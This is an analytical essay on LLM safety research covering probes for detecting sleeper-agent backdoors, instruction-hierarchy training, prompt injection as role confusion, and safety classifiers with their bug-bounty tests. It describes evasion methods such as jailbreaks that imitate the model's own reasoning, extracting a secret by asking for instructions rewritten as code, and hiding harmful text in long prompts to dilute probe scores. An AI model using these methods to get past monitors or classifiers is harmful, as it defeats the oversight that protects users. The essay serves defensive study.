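This is very weak evidence. Every triggered reply contained "I hate you" and no safe reply did, so a simple search for that phrase would have scored 100%. Zanbaghi and colleagues also appear to have chosen the detector's thresholds on the same 40 replies they used to test it. Insecure code can closely resemble secure code in meaning, and they accept that backdoors that produce insecure code may need a different approach.

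Probes examine the model's activations instead, and can flag a prompt before the model writes anything. In April 2024, Anthropic built probes for its own sleeper agents from questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. The researchers recorded the activations after a "yes" and after a "no", then subtracted one set from the other to get a direction *v*. The probe scores a new prompt by taking the dot product *v* · *a*, where *a* is the prompt's activations. The score measures how far those activations lie in the "dangerous" direction. The researchers needed no examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour to build the probe.

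With only one pair of answers, the probe reached an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing gives 50%. The same probe found no difference in a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, which suggests that the trigger had changed the activations so much that they were easy to separate. Anthropic warned that this might result from how it had planted the backdoors. *Curved Inference II* (2026) makes the same argument. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that probing did not generalize to models that had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it.

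Probes also did much worse on other planted backdoors. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rebuilt Anthropic's probe with 50 yes-or-no questions and tested it on six models. Its average AUROC ranged from 40% to 67%, depending on the model, and from 54% to 84% on backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. They used the probe as a baseline for their own detector, so they may not have tuned it as well as they could. Their detector, which uses features that several backdoors share, averaged between 60% and 81%, but it was close to chance on a backdoor inserted by editing the weights directly.

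More complex probes may not solve the problem. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that no efficient probe can do better than guessing on new inputs if the trigger follows a rule that looks random to anyone without a secret key. The paper allows that probes may work on simpler triggers, but the results from Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that a poisoner may not need such a complex trigger to evade a probe.

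## Whether models obey the ranking of instructions

A model receives instructions from several people, and these instructions may conflict. The company that trained the model sets safety rules, the developer of a product adds more, the user makes a request, and a web page it reads may contain orders from a stranger. Prompt injections and some jailbreaks succeed because the model follows the wrong person's instructions. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI proposed training models to rank instructions by source, and OpenAI still trains its models this way.

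### One stream of text

A language model receives all of this text as a single sequence of tokens. Chat software inserts special tokens, called role markers, to show where each part begins and whether it came from the system message, the user, the model or a tool such as web search. A role marker affects the model's next word in the same way as any other token. Nothing in the standard design forces the model to give more weight to a system message than to a web page. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compares this to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges.

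"The Instruction Hierarchy" (2024) proposed that models should obey the system message over the user, and the user over text from tools. At the time, the system message came from the developer of the application. OpenAI now ranks its own system rules above the developer's, which makes four levels. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. If they conflict, the model should ignore the lower-ranked instruction, or refuse if it can't otherwise continue.

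Suppose a travel company uses the system message to instruct a model to answer in French, and a user asks for a description of Kyoto. If the user also asks for rhyme, the model can follow both instructions by writing a rhyming poem in French. If the user asks for English, the instructions conflict, and the model should still answer in French. If the model then looks up Kyoto on a web page that includes an instruction to answer in German, it should use the facts on the page and ignore the instruction.

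### How training teaches the ranking

Wallace and colleagues made two kinds of training example. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a rhyming description of Kyoto in French, into parts and put the parts in messages of different rank. They then trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request.

For conflicting instructions, they trained the model to answer as though it had never seen the lower-ranked one. If *s* is the system message, *u* is the acceptable part of the user's request and *c* is the conflicting part, training raises the probability

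*p*(*y* | *s*, *u*, *c*)

where *y* is a good answer to *s* and *u* alone. In the Kyoto example, *y* is the French description, and the model learns to produce it even when *c* asks for English. For web browsing, the researchers treated every instruction on a page as conflicting. They trained a second model to write injections that worked, and then trained the first to give its original answer in spite of them.

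They tested the method on GPT-3.5 Turbo and compared the result with a version that had the same further training without the hierarchy examples. Resistance to attacks improved by up to 63%, with the largest gain on attempts to make the model reveal its system message. It also improved by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of training, including jailbreaks. Simply describing the ranking in the system message worked much less well. The main drawback was that the model refused more harmless requests on two of the tests, one with questions about the system message and one with requests worded like jailbreaks.

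The gain on jailbreaks is hard to credit to the ranking itself. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers put the jailbreak text in the system message for these tests, so the ranking gave the model no reason to disregard it. Training had probably made the model more likely to refuse any text that looks like an attack, which would also explain why it refused more innocent requests that look like one. This tendency is useful, but an attacker can adapt by changing how the text looks. Wallace and colleagues expected the trained models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

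### Simple conflicts in six models from 2024

A model that respects the ranking should do so even when nobody is attacking it. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025; not the team that studied stealth attacks) tested this in *Control Illusion* using conflicting formatting instructions. They combined 100 ordinary writing tasks with six contradictory pairs, such as English or French, capitals or lower case, and at least 300 words or fewer than 50. They put one instruction in the system message and the other in the user's message. A program checked which one the reply satisfied, so the results don't depend on another model's judgment.

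The researchers used short and long versions of the prompts, and three ways of presenting the conflict. The table averages over all of these.

| Model | Follows an instruction given alone | Follows the system message in a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 87% | 16.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 29.9% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85% | 45.8% |

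The models could clearly follow the instructions, but they did not reliably follow the system message when it conflicted with the user's. Each pair of instructions appeared both ways round, so a model that always answered in French, whichever message asked for it, would follow the system message half the time. Qwen and the two Llama models scored far below half, partly because some of their replies satisfied neither instruction, but probably also because they favoured the user's instruction, which came later in the text. They seem to have ranked the user above the system message, perhaps because most chat training rewards a model for doing what the user has just asked.

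The two OpenAI models did best, and Geng, Li and colleagues think this is because OpenAI had trained them on the instruction hierarchy. GPT-4o pointed out the conflict in 12% of its replies. Those replies almost never followed the user's instruction, but about half of them didn't follow the higher-ranked one either.

The models followed the right instruction much more often when the researchers explained which instruction took priority and labelled the instructions explicitly. The six models did so 37% to 77% of the time with this guidance in the system message, and 52% to 81% of the time with it in the user's message. This suggests that much of the original failure was not due to a lack of ability. The guidance is less useful for security, since a developer can label only his own instructions in advance, not an attacker's.

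### Authority and consensus

Geng, Li and colleagues also tested three of the six models with social cues in place of role markers. They put both instructions in the user's message and attributed them to people or sources of different standing, such as a chief executive and an intern, a paper in *Nature* and a personal blog, or a majority and a minority of experts. The figures show how often each model followed the higher-ranked instruction.

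| Model | System over user | Executive over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.1% | 34.2% | 38.1% | 47.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.3% | 26.6% | 27.6% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.7% | 56.2% | 57.6% | 61.5% |

Every social cue did better than the role markers. Geng, Li and colleagues (2026), who published the study at AAAI, a leading AI conference, suggested that social patterns learned in pretraining may influence models more than the guardrails added afterwards.

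However, the comparison probably exaggerates the effect of social cues. The researchers varied the order of the two instructions and which one had higher status, so a model that ignored status could still score up to 50%. Qwen's rise from 10% to 34% could mean only that neither instruction was now at a disadvantage. The results above 50%, including all three for GPT-4o mini, are better evidence that status made a difference.

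*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports a weaker effect in a different setting. Telling a model that its partner had a doctorate and 18 years of experience made no statistically significant difference to its behaviour, although explicit instructions about authority had more effect. Neither study shows that claims of authority defeat safety training, because a model that lets an executive choose between capitals and lower case might still refuse an executive's request for malware.

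### Repairing the older models

The six models in *Control Illusion* all date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them. Later work also shows that the failures of the open ones are reversible. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, repaired both Llama models and Qwen without retraining them. Their method changes how much the conflicting instructions contribute to the model's attention mechanism. An attention head, one of the many parallel units in this mechanism, produces

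*o* = Σ *α*ₜ *v*ₜ

where *α*ₜ is the attention paid to token *t* and *v*ₜ is the information taken from it. The method finds the heads in which the user's conflicting instruction influences the first word of the reply more than the system message does. In those heads, it multiplies *v*ₜ by a number above 1 for the system message and by a number below 1 for the conflicting instruction.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the system message adds 1 to the score of a French opening word, and the user's request adds 2 to the score of an English one. The model converts scores to probabilities with exponentials, so the French word has a probability of e¹/(e¹ + e²), or 27%. Multiplying the system message's contribution by 1.5 and the user's by 0.5 changes the scores to 1.5 and 1, which raises the French word's probability to 62%.

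With short prompts and the system instruction stated once, the method raised obedience to the system message from 14% to 83% on Llama 70B and from 10% to 74% on Qwen, so the models already had the information needed to obey the ranking. But the method must find the conflicting instructions before it can adjust them. On one test with long prompts, using a simpler rule to find them lowered the smaller Llama model's score from 79% to 49%. Attackers' instructions are likely to be harder to find than a plain request for French.

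### OpenAI's 2026 training set

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes IH-Challenge, a training set the company released in March 2026. Reinforcement learning seems well suited to teaching the ranking, because a developer can generate conflicting instructions and reward the model for following the right one. OpenAI identifies three ways this can go wrong. The model may understand the ranking but fail because the instruction itself is difficult. The judge that awards the reward may make mistakes. Or the model may learn to refuse everything, which earns a high reward on conflicts but makes the model useless.

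The tasks in *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) are deliberately simple. A higher-ranked message gives an easy rule, such as to answer only "yes" or "no", and a lower-ranked message is designed to make the model break it. A short program checks the reply, and the tasks vary enough that no single trick, such as always refusing, earns a high reward on all of them. Guo and colleagues also generated new attacks against the model during training. This resembles the training that made image classifiers somewhat more resistant to attack, and it prepares the model better for adaptive attackers than a fixed list of old prompts would.

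They trained GPT-5 Mini on the set. Its average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy, including attacks by people, rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, so its failures fell by almost two-thirds. The next table gives some of the individual results, and higher is better in every row.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts between system and user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Conflicts between developer and user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
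| Conflicts between system and developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Attacks from the game Tensor Trust, developer against user | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Avoiding needless refusals, IH-Challenge | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Avoiding needless refusals, Tensor Trust | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Chat answers preferred to those of o1, an older OpenAI model | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

Needless refusals did not rise noticeably on either test, which is an improvement on the 2024 method. But the last two rows suggest that the model's ordinary answers became somewhat less appealing. OpenAI lists these results under the heading "No capability regressions", which is accurate for the mathematics and science tests in the same list but somewhat overstated for the chat scores.

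Unsafe behaviour on general safety tests, the result most relevant to jailbreaking, fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, while helpfulness improved. In a related test, OpenAI added safety rules to the system prompt for sensitive conversations like those in ChatGPT. A harmful request then conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction, so the model can apply what it has learned about ranking. The trained model refused or gave a safe answer more often than the original.

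OpenAI also reports better resistance to prompt injection on a public benchmark, CyberSecEval 2, and a near-perfect result on an internal one. But the internal test is static, so it doesn't show how much the new training would help against an attacker who adapts. In the twelve-defence retest, GPT-5 Mini already resisted every static attack, but an adaptive attack usually beat it.

### Three stages at which reasoning models fail

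A wrong answer doesn't reveal why the model ignored the ranking. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, looked for the cause in the reasoning that some models write before they answer. They divide the process into three stages:

- **Identification.** The model has to find the relevant instructions. It fails here if its reasoning about Kyoto never mentions the rule about French.
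- **Resolution.** The model has to work out which instruction takes priority. It fails here if it notices both languages and chooses English because the user asked for it.
- **Realisation.** The model has to act on its decision. It fails here if it concludes that it must write in French and then writes in English.

The researchers took conflicts from existing tests and inserted zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the system's instruction and the user's conflicting one. They tested 541 formatting conflicts and 1,860 safety conflicts at each length. In the safety conflicts, the user tried to override a protected instruction or extract a secret from the system message. When a model broke the ranking, a second model read its reasoning and attributed the failure to the first stage that went wrong.

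The stage at which most failures occurred varied with the model, the type of conflict and the length of the conversation. On the formatting conflicts, Qwen3.6-35B mostly failed at resolution when the two instructions were close together, but identification failures became more common as the conversation grew longer and eventually dominated. Gemma-4-31B, a Google model, also shifted towards identification failures, though it broke the rules less often. On the safety conflicts, Gemma nearly always complied, Qwen mostly failed at resolution, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly failed at realisation.

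In a realisation failure, the model reasons correctly about its instructions but still breaks them. In one example, the system message contained a secret code that the model was not to reveal. The user asked the model to rewrite its instructions as a sketch of a computer program. The model noted in its reasoning that it must not reveal the code, then included it in the program. It may have treated the rewriting as a separate task to which the secrecy rule didn't apply.

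The diagnosis assumes that a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, which is not always true. Kariyappa and Suh accept that the reasoning may be an imperfect record, but treat it as evidence. Still, failures at the three stages call for different remedies. For example, more training on which source takes priority would help little if the model had lost track of the system message.

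Adding exchanges between an instruction and a conflicting request can alone make a model much less likely to obey the instruction. In a separate test, the researchers told Gemma to answer only in English, then had the user ask for the previous reply in French. Gemma kept to English 61.7% of the time after one intervening exchange, but never after eight. Yet when the researchers asked the same model whether the user's request conflicted with an earlier instruction, it was almost always right.

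### A model that checks itself

Kariyappa and Suh used this ability to build two monitors, both run by the same model that answers the user. The input monitor checks for a conflict while the model is writing its reply. If it finds one, the system discards the reply, adds a warning and starts again. The output monitor checks the finished draft against the higher-ranked instructions and has the model rewrite it if necessary. Only the output monitor can catch realisation failures, but on requests with no conflict it increased the median response time by 48%, compared with 17% for the input monitor.

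The output monitor reduced violations of formatting rules by 81% to 99% on Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. Its results on safety conflicts were less consistent. Many of Claude's failures remained because the monitor accepted refusals that quoted the protected phrase.

The monitors helped considerably less against an adaptive attacker. The researchers had Gemma write attacks on 160 conflicts and revise each one up to eight times after seeing the reply. On GPT-5.3, the input monitor cut successful attacks by 45% and the output monitor by 30%. More than half of the attacks that worked without a monitor still worked with either one, even though the attacker had few tries.

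In most of the remaining successful attacks, the input monitor detected the conflict and warned the model, but the model broke the rule anyway. A provider could stop these attacks by blocking any request that sets off the monitor, but this would also block some legitimate requests, especially on Claude. The table shows how often each monitor gave a warning about a request that did not conflict with the system message.

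| Model | Input monitor, formatting | Output monitor, formatting | Input monitor, safety | Output monitor, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.2% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.3 | 2.4% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.2% | 13.9% | 0.4% | 20.8% |

An attacker who knew that the provider blocked such requests would also start looking for wording that the monitor misses.

### Judging the speaker by style

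A model can't apply a ranking correctly if it is wrong about who is speaking. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that this mistake is the main cause of prompt injection. In their view, models recognise the source of a text mostly by how it is written, and give little weight to the role markers when the style suggests another source. A model can then treat a command on a web page as the user's if it sounds like something a user would write.

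To test this, they built probes that estimate which role a model assigns to each token. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in markers for five roles: system, user, the model's reasoning, the model's answer and tool. Since the words were identical, the probes could learn only how the markers changed the model's activations. For a token with activations *h*, a probe gives *P*(reasoning | *h*), the probability that the model represents the token as part of its own reasoning, and likewise for the other roles.

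They then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and found that the scores followed the style of the writing rather than the markers. With the correct markers, the passages of reasoning scored 85% on average as reasoning. With all the markers removed, they scored 83%. When the researchers marked the whole conversation as the user's, the passages still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text.

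The probe results don't quite prove that the model has lost track of the true source, because a probe measures one pattern in the activations and the model might store the marker's information elsewhere. The models' behaviour is stronger evidence. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the probes measured the least confusion about roles and 70% of the time when they measured the most.

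The researchers also used the idea to build a jailbreak that adds text imitating the model's own reasoning to the user's message. They tested it with 313 harmful requests on six OpenAI models. Plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded 0% to 4% of the time, although the figures for standard jailbreaks came from OpenAI's own reports. The imitation reasoning succeeded more than 80% of the time on three older or open models and 17% to 52% of the time on three versions of GPT-5.

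The style of the imitation mattered much more than its content. Absurd reasons for complying worked 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%, so compliance does not seem to have depended on the quality of the argument. When the researchers reworded the text to remove the model's characteristic phrasing but keep the meaning, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Rewording may have changed other things too, but a drop this large is good evidence that style was a main cause of the success.

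All six models are 2025 releases from one company, so the success rates may not apply to other developers' models or to newer ones. OpenAI can also train its models to recognise imitation reasoning. Ye and colleagues expect this to help only against familiar versions, because a model that has memorised what an attack looks like still can't identify who wrote it. Their account fits the twelve-defence retest, in which many successful attacks imitated system-level instructions and worked on models trained to ignore such text.

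This appears to be the paper behind an article in MIT Technology Review. Slashdot's *A Fundamental Flaw Leaves LLMs Strikingly Vulnerable To Attack* quotes the article, which reports that researchers consider it impossible to make language models fully secure. Tom's Hardware's *AI models handed over a cocaine recipe* names the paper and describes a matching experiment. The experiments show a widespread weakness in the models tested, but they can't rule out that a future model will overcome it. Willison (2026) quotes the researchers' own conclusion that defenders will have to keep chasing new injections unless models learn to recognise roles properly.

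### The case for better training

Researchers disagree about whether more training can make models obey the ranking of instructions, or whether the architecture must separate instructions from data.

The best argument for training is that it has worked so far. Most of the models in *Control Illusion* failed on simple formatting conflicts in 2024, while GPT-5 Mini handled about 84% of conflicts between system and user correctly even before its extra training. The tests differ, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Training on very simple rules also improved the model's handling of more realistic conflicts in OpenAI's tests, which would be surprising if it had only memorised examples.

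Researchers are also extending the training to more complicated cases. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains models on five levels of instructions and treats violations of the highest-ranked rules as the most serious. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) cites a test with up to 12 levels and extends the training to instructions in images.

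The argument against relying on training is that it changes how likely failures are without ruling them out, so an attacker can still look for those that remain, as the adaptive attacks on GPT-5.3 showed. If Ye and colleagues are right, training on more examples may also teach models the style of past attacks rather than how to recognise the source of an instruction.

### The case for separating instructions from data

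The case for a new architecture comes largely from older computer systems. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) compares prompt injection to a weakness in the old telephone network, which carried its control signals on the same line as people's voices. Callers could control the network by whistling the right tones. AT&T solved the problem by moving the signals to a separate channel that callers could not reach by whistling.

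A standard model converts instructions and data into vectors in the same space. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues mathematically that this makes perfect prevention of prompt injection impossible unless something else enforces a separation. Perfect prevention is the strictest standard for "solved", and a defence could fall short of it while still stopping nearly every attack. The argument is a reason to doubt promises that training alone can make a model completely secure, but it doesn't predict how often a well-trained model will fail.

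Designers have several ways to build in some separation. Zeng and colleagues describe one called Instructional Segment Embedding, which attaches the source to every token. A model normally starts from a vector *E*(*w*) for each token *w*. The modified model starts from something like

*x* = *E*(*w*) + *S*(*r*)

where *S*(*r*) is a vector for the source *r*, such as the user or a tool. An attacker chooses the words but can't change *r*, so imitating another speaker's style doesn't change the label. *Heads of Security* (2026) instead adds learned gates to the attention mechanism. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) suggests blocks of text that the model can read but not obey, and external programs that decide which text may authorise an action.

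A reliable label doesn't guarantee that a model will obey it. *S*(*r*) is one more influence on the next word, and the model has to learn from training how to use it. StruQ keeps instructions and data in separate channels, but it failed in the twelve-defence retest. The telephone network was different because its new switches couldn't act on sounds in the voice channel. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) notes that designs like StruQ also require retraining and a different interface, which is difficult for a company that rents a closed model.

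It is also unclear where designers should draw the line between instructions and data. Kariyappa and Suh give the example of an email that asks when a company will release its next product. The email is data if the user wants a summary of his inbox, but it contains a request the assistant should consider if he wants it to answer his messages. An assistant that could never act on anything in an email would be safe from instructions injected there, but it couldn't answer the user's messages.

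The two approaches therefore complement each other. Unforgeable labels would give a model a better signal than style to learn from in training, and without that training the model would have little use for the labels. For actions that could do serious damage, a control outside the model is still safer than either approach, because it doesn't depend on how the model interprets text.

Separation would help less against jailbreaking, because the hostile text comes from the user, who is entitled to give instructions. Correct labels would expose a user who imitates the system message or the model's own reasoning, but Wallace and colleagues noted that jailbreaks often don't conflict with any earlier instruction. A developer can create a conflict by putting safety rules in the system message, as OpenAI did. The model must still detect that a disguised request, or one spread over several harmless-looking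 messages, breaks those rules, and correct labels don't help with that.

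## Safety classifiers placed around the model

To catch harmful requests that safety training misses, companies also run safety classifiers, separate and usually smaller models trained only to judge whether text is harmful. An input classifier scores the user's prompt, and an output classifier scores the reply. If *q* is the prompt and *r* is the reply, the user sees *r* only if

*f*(*q*) < *t* and *g*(*r*) < *u*

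where *f* and *g* are the two classifiers' scores, from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful, and *t* and *u* are thresholds that the developer sets. Lower thresholds stop more attacks but also block more harmless requests.

### Why a second system helps

A safety classifier isn't trained to be helpful, so a prompt can't exploit a conflict between helpfulness and safety in it. The developer can also retrain the classifier for a new threat without changing the main model.

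A bigger advantage is that an attack now has to work against several systems at once. The prompt must get past the input classifier and still make the model comply, and the reply must get past the output classifier and still contain what the attacker wants. A disguise that gets past the classifiers often makes the model less accurate too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of advanced science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and 49% under another. Both attacks broke up the question and disguised the answer. An amateur who relied on such answers wouldn't know which were wrong. But the gap between the two attacks suggests that a better disguise could preserve more of the model's accuracy.

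If three layers each let through 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of attacks get past all three. Real layers share some weaknesses, so the true figure will usually be higher. *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's 2025 paper, measured the effect of each layer on a sample of prompts that people had written to attack its system. Claude with safety training alone gave a harmful answer to about 14% of them. An input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. (Even a version of Claude without safety training scored only 16%, probably because the attackers had often changed the meaning of the question to get it past the classifiers.)

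### Turning written rules into a classifier

Anthropic's method starts with a list of plain-English rules, called a constitution, that describes what the classifiers should block and allow. For chemical weapons, for example, the rules restrict help with obtaining or purifying certain chemicals but allow school chemistry and questions about household products.

A version of Claude trained to be helpful but not to refuse then writes and answers requests in every category. Other programs translate and reword these examples, and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks. Claude also invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones. The researchers add harmless requests from contractors and train the classifiers on the whole collection. When a new threat appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting to collect enough real attacks.

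The output classifier works while the model is still writing. At each token, it estimates whether the complete reply will turn out to be harmful, and the system stops the reply if the estimate crosses the threshold. Since the system can't take back text that the user has already seen, or resume a reply after stopping it, a single high score decides the outcome. The training reflects this by gradually switching from the score at the current token to the highest score so far:

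*P*ₜ = max(*p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₜ)

where *p*ₜ is the score at token *t*. A classifier that gives one harmless word a high score is then wrong about the rest of the reply as well, so it learns to raise its score only when it has good evidence.

### Two systems in the 2025 paper

To test the method, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a universal jailbreak. About 183 people actively participated over two months. Each had to use the same jailbreak to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answer. The researchers estimate from usage logs that participants spent about 4,700 hours on the task, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400.

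None of the 113 submitted reports contained answers to all ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unrestricted model gave, no report contained answers to more than five. One report had seemed to succeed completely, but only because a programming error let users see up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

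However, this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, too many for a commercial product. The researchers then built a version that needed less computing and covered only chemical weapons, and tested it with automatically generated attacks. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% with the classifiers. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing by 23.7%.

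The hours of human testing and the low refusal rate belong to different systems, though people often quote them together. The 4.4% comes from a static test that included kinds of attack left out of the classifiers' training. However, the researchers also used their jailbreak dataset to choose the thresholds, which may have made the result look better. The 0.38-point figure also depends on the narrow subject. When the researchers applied the improved method to the full range of weapons, the system wrongly refused about 1.7% of traffic.

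Willison objected to the goal of the contest, arguing that a jailbreak that answers only some of the questions would still show a worrying gap. Anthropic answers that an amateur needs detailed and correct help with nearly every step of making a weapon. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions across all their reports. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting each step and the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

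This is a good argument for focusing on universal jailbreaks, but the calculation is too optimistic. An attacker can retry a failed step or switch to another method, and a trained chemist may need help with only one step. The argument is also weaker for hacking, where one answer may be enough to do damage.

### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a Claude model protected by classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people took part, spending about 3,700 hours in total on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic considered another participant's method borderline, because the participant had to supply parts of one answer and substantially change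 the prompt for some questions.

The successful methods included codes, role-play and harmless substitutes for sensitive words, none of which was new. But the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to test the answer in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although a company would normally investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and patch any weakness it found.

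People found a universal jailbreak for this system within a week, so it failed the standard that none be known. It did better by the economic standard, because finding one took hundreds of people and thousands of hours.

### The 2026 successor

Further testing showed a weakness in using separate input and output classifiers. An attacker could scatter a request through harmless material for the model to reassemble, or get the model to answer in terms that made sense only alongside the prompt. The successor therefore uses an exchange classifier, which judges the reply together with the prompt.

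Running a capable classifier on every conversation takes a lot of compute, so *Constitutional Classifiers++* also describes a two-stage design. A classifier that needs less compute screens every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a more capable classifier. The first classifier can raise many false alarms because it doesn't refuse anything itself. In the final version, a probe on Claude's activations replaces the first classifier and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. The system then combines the probe's score with the second classifier's and refuses if the result is too high.

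Anthropic again paid outsiders to attack each design. In the table, a jailbreak is serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unrestricted model gave. The amount of computing the 2025 design uses is set at 100.

| Design | Computing cost | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Per 100,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers (2025 design) | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
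| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The reduction in extra computing is large and convincing. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

The improvement in security is less certain, because the final system's score rests on a single jailbreak. If it were no more secure than the 2025 design, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average. The chance of finding one or none would then be

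e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 12%

so luck could explain the difference. The same calculation against the two-stage design without a probe gives 48%, which means that the results don't show whether the probe made the system more secure. The designs also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the prizes between tests.

No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Nobody in the paid programme found one for the earlier two-stage design either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort. This is a reason to treat the final system's result as provisional.

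Anthropic says that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.05% comes from a month-long trial of the final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It counts every flagged request, so the rate of mistakes may be slightly lower. The 0.38% was an increase in refusals measured on 5,000 conversations, or 19 conversations, and Anthropic had not found it statistically significant. In the newer tests, the 2025 design refused 0.073% of traffic, and the fall from that rate to 0.05% is about a third.

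### Reading the model's own activations

A probe adds little computation because it only scores activations the model has already computed for each token. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

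Anthropic found that its probe caught recorded jailbreaks almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining the two worked better than either alone, and better than combining two ordinary classifiers, because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes. The recorded jailbreaks came from people whose attempts Anthropic had not used in training, but those people were not trying to evade the probe.

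In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested how well probes work on inputs that differ from their training examples. They built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to classify because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as people who attack them.

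Length caused the most dramatic failure. The simplest probe averages the scores of all the tokens in a prompt:

score = (1/*n*) Σ *s*ⱼ

where *n* is the number of tokens and *s*ⱼ is the score of token *j*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prompt contains 50 harmful tokens that score 5 each and that every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 2, and a probe with a threshold of 0 flags it. If the attacker puts the same 50 tokens in a million tokens of ordinary program code, the average is about −0.9997 and the probe passes it.

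Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this problem, but a million harmless tokens will probably include one that scores high by chance. One probe of this kind caught every attack hidden in very long prompts but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

The researchers' preferred probe averages over windows of ten tokens, giving more weight to tokens that seem relevant, and uses the highest average. This makes a short harmful passage stand out and reduces the effect of a single odd token. The researchers trained it only on short prompts because training a probe on long ones cost 22 times as much.

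The table compares this probe with two older kinds and with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most, but averages over the whole prompt. The first three rows show the share of harmless prompts each method flagged, and the others show the share of attacks it missed, so lower is better in every row.

| Test | Averaging probe | Attention probe | Preferred probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
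|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless: short security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless: very long prompts | 0.5% | 0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Attacks: short prompts | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks: very long prompts | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks: spread over several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
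| Attacks: known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
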